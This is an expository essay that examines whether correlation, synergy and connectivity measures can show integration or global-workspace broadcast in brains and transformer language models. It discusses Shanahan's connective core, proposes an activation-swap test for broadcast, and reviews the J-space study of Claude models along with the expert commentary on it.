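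Several pruning studies found that models can lose some of their middle layers with little effect, which gives some reason to doubt that these layers are important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that don't require much integration. Their own results fit this explanation only partly. Many of the prompts in their first ablation test were very simple, such as "Why do people wear sunglasses?", yet removing synergistic heads still had a larger effect than removing random ones. Reporting the effect separately for each of the six categories would show whether it grows with task difficulty.

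A more decisive experiment would compare training the more synergistic heads in each layer with training the less synergistic heads in the same layer. If the more synergistic heads still gave better results, the heads' layer could not be the reason. Comparing heads within layers would also improve the ablation tests.

### Who has tested the idea

The papers that support one another here share many authors. Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano and Fernando Rosas co-wrote both the brain study and the language model study, and Rosas also co-wrote the position paper. Luppi and Mediano contributed to Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, which Riedl and Rosas cite as evidence that synergy is useful for computation. In that study, synergistic dynamics and prediction performance increased together as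 the researchers optimized a type of artificial network.

The studies share a definition of synergy as well as authors. Shared authorship is normal for a new method and doesn't make the results wrong, but a flaw in the definition could produce the same pattern in both brains and language models.

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, report that other researchers independently found a similar synergistic architecture in the brain using a decomposition based on entropy instead of mutual information. Applying that method to attention heads would show whether the resemblance between models and brains depends on how this group measures synergy.

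## What connectivity measures can say about integration

Synergy is only one thing researchers mean when they call a brain or a model integrated. In the loosest sense, a system is integrated if its parts vary together. *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* (2018), for instance, describes integration as a "global coordinative coupling" of distinct brain regions. In network studies, the word usually refers to short paths and to connector hubs that link communities. Broadcast is a stricter sense, in which one piece of content becomes available to many processes, each of which can use it in its own way.

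| Sense of integration | What tracks it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | Correlation, mutual information | Whether the parts affect one another |
| Short paths and connector hubs | Global efficiency, path length, participation coefficient | Whether anything travels along the paths |
| Synergy | Information decomposition | Whether the system uses the combined information |
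| Broadcast | The effects of changing one content on many processes | Whether contents compete for access |

A system can be highly integrated as measured by correlation and path length even if its units exchange no information. Suppose eight units all copy a coin flip made outside the system. Every pair of units has a correlation of 1 and is one step apart in the resulting network, but nothing has passed between them, and any two together carry only the same single bit that each carries alone.

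Suppose one unit sends its value, 0 or 1, to ten receivers, and each receiver outputs the exclusive-or of that value and its own coin flip. Every pairwise correlation in this system is zero, so a correlation graph would have no links and the sender would not be a hub. Yet changing the sender's value changes all ten outputs. A real broadcast would rarely leave no correlation at all, but the more a receiver's response depends on its own context, the weaker its correlation with the sender tends to be.

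### Shanahan's connective core

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, did much to interest neuroscientists in hubs as a means of integration. In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012), he asked how an animal applies everything it knows to a new situation. One example is Betty, a crow that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty had to combine what she knew about bending things with what she knew about using tools to get food, apparently for the first time.

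Shanahan describes this as forming a coalition, a temporary combination of sensory, motor and memory processes that controls what the animal does. Wiring every process directly to every other would take far too many connections, since 1,000 processes form 499,500 pairs. Shanahan hypothesizes that the brain instead relies on a connective core, a small set of hub regions that are central to the whole network and densely linked to one another. Information from anywhere in the forebrain can enter the core and spread back out, so any two processes can influence each other.

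Such hubs are not enough, because the core must also have limited capacity, so that one coalition of processes dominates at a time and the brain moves through a series of states. Coalitions must compete for the core and the winner must exclude the others, whereas a telephone network shares its lines among all callers. The winning content must also influence processes across the brain, which respond only if it is relevant to them. Shanahan cautions that a connective core is "no guarantee of cognitive sophistication". It may have first evolved because it saves space and energy.

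These requirements concern how activity unfolds as well as how the network is wired. Shanahan's *A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition*, an earlier computer simulation, builds a workspace from regions that excite one another in loops and can sustain activity patterns. Outlying groups of neurons inhibit one another as they compete to influence the workspace, and feedback from the workspace amplifies some of these groups. His later overview, *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, suggests that synchronized rhythms could support both broadcast and competition, because regions that oscillate together can exchange information while excluding others.

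Shanahan and colleagues identified the five hubs in the pigeon brain from nerve fibers rather than correlations, so the hubs show where influence could flow. But Baars and colleagues (2013) argue that no single anatomical hub can account for the brain's capacity to broadcast. They propose a "functional hub," a changing capacity that can arise wherever several streams of input converge on one interpretation.

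### Correlation and influence in the brain

Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity from effective connectivity, the influence one part of the brain exerts on another. They estimate effective connectivity by stimulating a region and recording the response elsewhere, or by fitting models of directed influence to recordings.

Different patterns of influence can produce the same correlations. Suppose region A drives B and B drives C, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. A and C then correlate at 0.64. If B instead drives both A and C, all three correlations are the same. But raising A by one standard deviation raises C by 0.64 standard deviations in the first case and has no effect on C in the second. B has the strongest connections in both cases, though it relays A's influence in the first and is the source of influence in the second.

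Better estimates of influence between regions would still not establish competition or limited capacity, because these concern contents, and two contents can compete within the same set of regions. To measure capacity, researchers have to add contents until some drop out. Averaging a graph over a whole recording can also obscure a sequence of coalitions. If a hub correlates at 0.8 with one community and 0 with another for half the time, and the reverse for the other half, its average correlation with each is 0.4, the same as for a hub with a steady correlation of 0.4 with both.

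Even the groups in a correlation network may not reflect what the brain is doing. In *Model connectivity*, Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of finding brain networks in nine people listening to stories, with the surface of the cortex divided into 20,484 points. One method grouped points whose activity correlated over time. The other, model connectivity, fitted a model that predicts each point's activity from the sounds and word meanings in the stories, then grouped points that respond to meaning in similar ways.

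The correlation method produced 14 spatially broad networks. The models of word meaning reliably predicted activity in only six of them, compared with 11 of the 12 networks from model connectivity. The correlation networks also tracked recording quality. Across the cortex, the signal quality at each point correlated at 0.63 with the average signal quality of its network, compared with 0.08 for model connectivity.

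The comparison is somewhat biased toward model connectivity. Meschke and colleagues judged both sets of networks by how well word meaning predicted their activity, but only model connectivity had used word meaning to form its networks. One of the eight correlation networks that failed this test covers the early auditory cortex, which takes part in listening to a story. Model connectivity also put 63% of the cortex into a single leftover network, which makes it harder for its networks to reflect local differences in signal quality. But the researchers compared both results with randomly rotated maps of the same networks, and the correlation networks still matched signal quality far more closely than chance would predict.

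Language models have no scanner noise, but differences in variance and a few extreme values can similarly shape a correlation graph. Researchers could adapt model connectivity by predicting each unit's activity from properties of the text, such as topic, word frequency and position, and comparing the fitted weights. This would help identify why two units correlate, but it wouldn't show that either affects the other.

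### Which way information moves in a transformer

Within each token position, a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. An attention head can read from an earlier token only what that token's residual stream contained when it reached the head's layer. Information can therefore return to an earlier layer only when the model generates a token and then reads it as input. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each generated token can carry at most 15.6 bits back to the first layer.

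A hub in a transformer can therefore only collect information from earlier layers and pass it to later ones. It can't exchange signals in a loop with the units around it, the way regions in Shanahan's simulation do. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the sixth layer has 60 heads in earlier layers and 72 in later ones, while a head in the first layer has none before it and a head in the last layer has none after it. So even before training, the middle layers are best placed to both collect and distribute information, which is another reason to compare heads within the same layer when testing for a synergistic core.

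The residual stream also makes the pattern of connections less informative. Shanahan points out that a brain region can directly influence only the regions it connects to, so the wiring is good evidence of how information flows. On the internet, data can take many routes between two computers, so the physical connections provide very little evidence of its flow. A transformer is closer to the internet in this respect because all later blocks read the same stream. Some blocks read certain directions more strongly than others, but a head's output is available throughout the later layers even if the head isn't a hub, and integration depends on how many of those layers use it.

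A hub in an undirected correlation graph could be a unit whose output many later units use, or one that combines the outputs of many earlier units. It could also do neither and just share an input with the units it correlates with. Zheng and colleagues' hub ablation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither do the low bridge scores of important heads in Huang and colleagues' study.

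### A test of broadcast

A more direct test would change the content at a candidate hub and count how many separate processes respond. Researchers could take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they mention France or China, and replace the hub's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second. For each community of units in later layers, they could then calculate

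s = (a_new − a_old) · (a_alt − a_old) / ‖a_alt − a_old‖²

where a_old is the community's activity on the France prompt, a_alt is its activity on the China prompt, and a_new is its activity on the France prompt after the replacement. If nothing changes, s is 0. If the community responds as it would to China, s is 1. Disturbances in random directions would average out to about 0, however large they were.

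Researchers should also try the same replacement on many tasks, such as naming the country's capital, translating a word into its language, and writing a story set there, and count an answer only if it fits the new content. Suppose changing a hub gives an s above 0.5 in six of eight communities and the right new answer on nine of 12 tasks, while changing a comparable non-hub affects one community and one task. This would be good evidence that the hub broadcasts content. If changing the hub affected many communities but in no consistent direction, the hub would more likely be setting the general scale of activity. If changing non-hubs had equally wide effects, the number of correlations would not help identify which units broadcast.

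The non-hubs would need to match the hubs in layer, average activity and variance, and the replacements would need to be equally large for both. The communities should also come from a different source than the graph that identified the hubs. The groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues tested by ablation would be good candidates. Several units may hold copies of the same content, so the researchers should also replace groups of hubs together.

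Researchers could test for competition by using prompts with two unrelated contents and strengthening one of them at the hubs. If the two compete for a shared resource, the other content should lose influence on all the tasks that use it. Researchers could then estimate the resource's capacity by adding more contents.

### Starting from content instead of connections

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report experiments much like part of this test, though they did not look for hubs in a connectivity graph. They started from global workspace theory, which also inspired Shanahan's work. The theory holds that the brain has many specialized processes, and that people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes. Gurnee and colleagues looked for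 contents that Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, could put into words, then tested whether the models also used those contents for other purposes.

To find them, they developed the Jacobian lens, which calculates

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ for one token, and h_final is the stream at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final, and E is an average over tokens in 1,000 texts. Combining J with the matrix that turns the final stream into predictions gives a direction in the stream for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

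The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

The experiment most relevant to broadcast applied the same swap to several tasks. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four tasks for each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly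 present in the J-space.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of Spanish for that of French while it was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This is consistent with the model using a workspace for flexible tasks but not for more routine processing.

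Another experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role or is one of many places where the same content could be changed. It represented each intermediate concept as the model's average activity over prompts that imply it, then split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the change was kept from spreading into the J-space.

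Gurnee and colleagues also identified attention heads that copy J-space directions strongly and accurately from one token to another. They switched off the top 1% of these heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads in the same layers. With the copying heads off, 67% of the leading words in the J-space remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% with the random heads off. The model's top prediction changed for only 5% of tokens, compared with 2% for the random heads, but its ability to report a concept that the researchers had added to its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the random heads did not reduce this ability.

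These results give a reason to doubt that correlation graphs would reveal a workspace even if a model had one. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, so a graph of hidden-state coordinates would mostly reflect other activity. Its directions are also spread over coordinates that carry other information, so its content could be widely used without any single coordinate being a hub.

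### Does the J-space meet the requirements?

Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, called the work a landmark but questioned how closely the J-space matches the theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) focuses on capacity, competition and the lack of recurrent loops.

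About 25 J-space directions are typically active at once, whereas most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But several directions can represent one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache consider this consistent with limited capacity, but it's unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

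Dehaene and Naccache expect content to enter the brain's workspace suddenly and completely, a process called ignition. After they raised this with the Anthropic team, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model artificial blends of two country names. In the early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activity for one country or the other. This looks like competition between two readings of a word. It is weaker evidence of competition for the workspace, because the model's activity as a whole also settled on one country, though the J-space did so slightly sooner. Holding a concept in mind also made the model worse at multi-step arithmetic. That is closer to what the theory predicts, but Dehaene and Naccache describe the effect as moderate.

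Transformers' lack of loops is a clearer difference from brains. A brain can sustain a thought through continuing activity, while a transformer can process it only for a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can function like a short loop and that attention lets the model retrieve earlier states, so it has less need to keep them active. That may be enough for broadcast, but it is not the mechanism that Shanahan or Dehaene and Naccache propose.

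In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish between a set of widely usable contents, a unified stream of them, and a full global workspace. They find strong evidence for widely usable contents but inconclusive evidence for the other two. Different contents might become usable through separate mechanisms and have little effect on one another. They also suggest that the wide influence of the J-space directions may come partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. Because the attention-head scores are averages, they could also reflect heads that each carry only some of the contents.

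Butlin and colleagues also point out that a global workspace connects specialized modules, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that Claude has such modules. In the country experiment, naming a capital, a language and a continent are separate tasks, but a single circuit for recalling facts about countries could perform all three. If so, the swap would change many answers by affecting only that circuit. Measuring how separate communities of neurons respond to the swap would help determine whether the content is broadcast or just used repeatedly by the same circuit.
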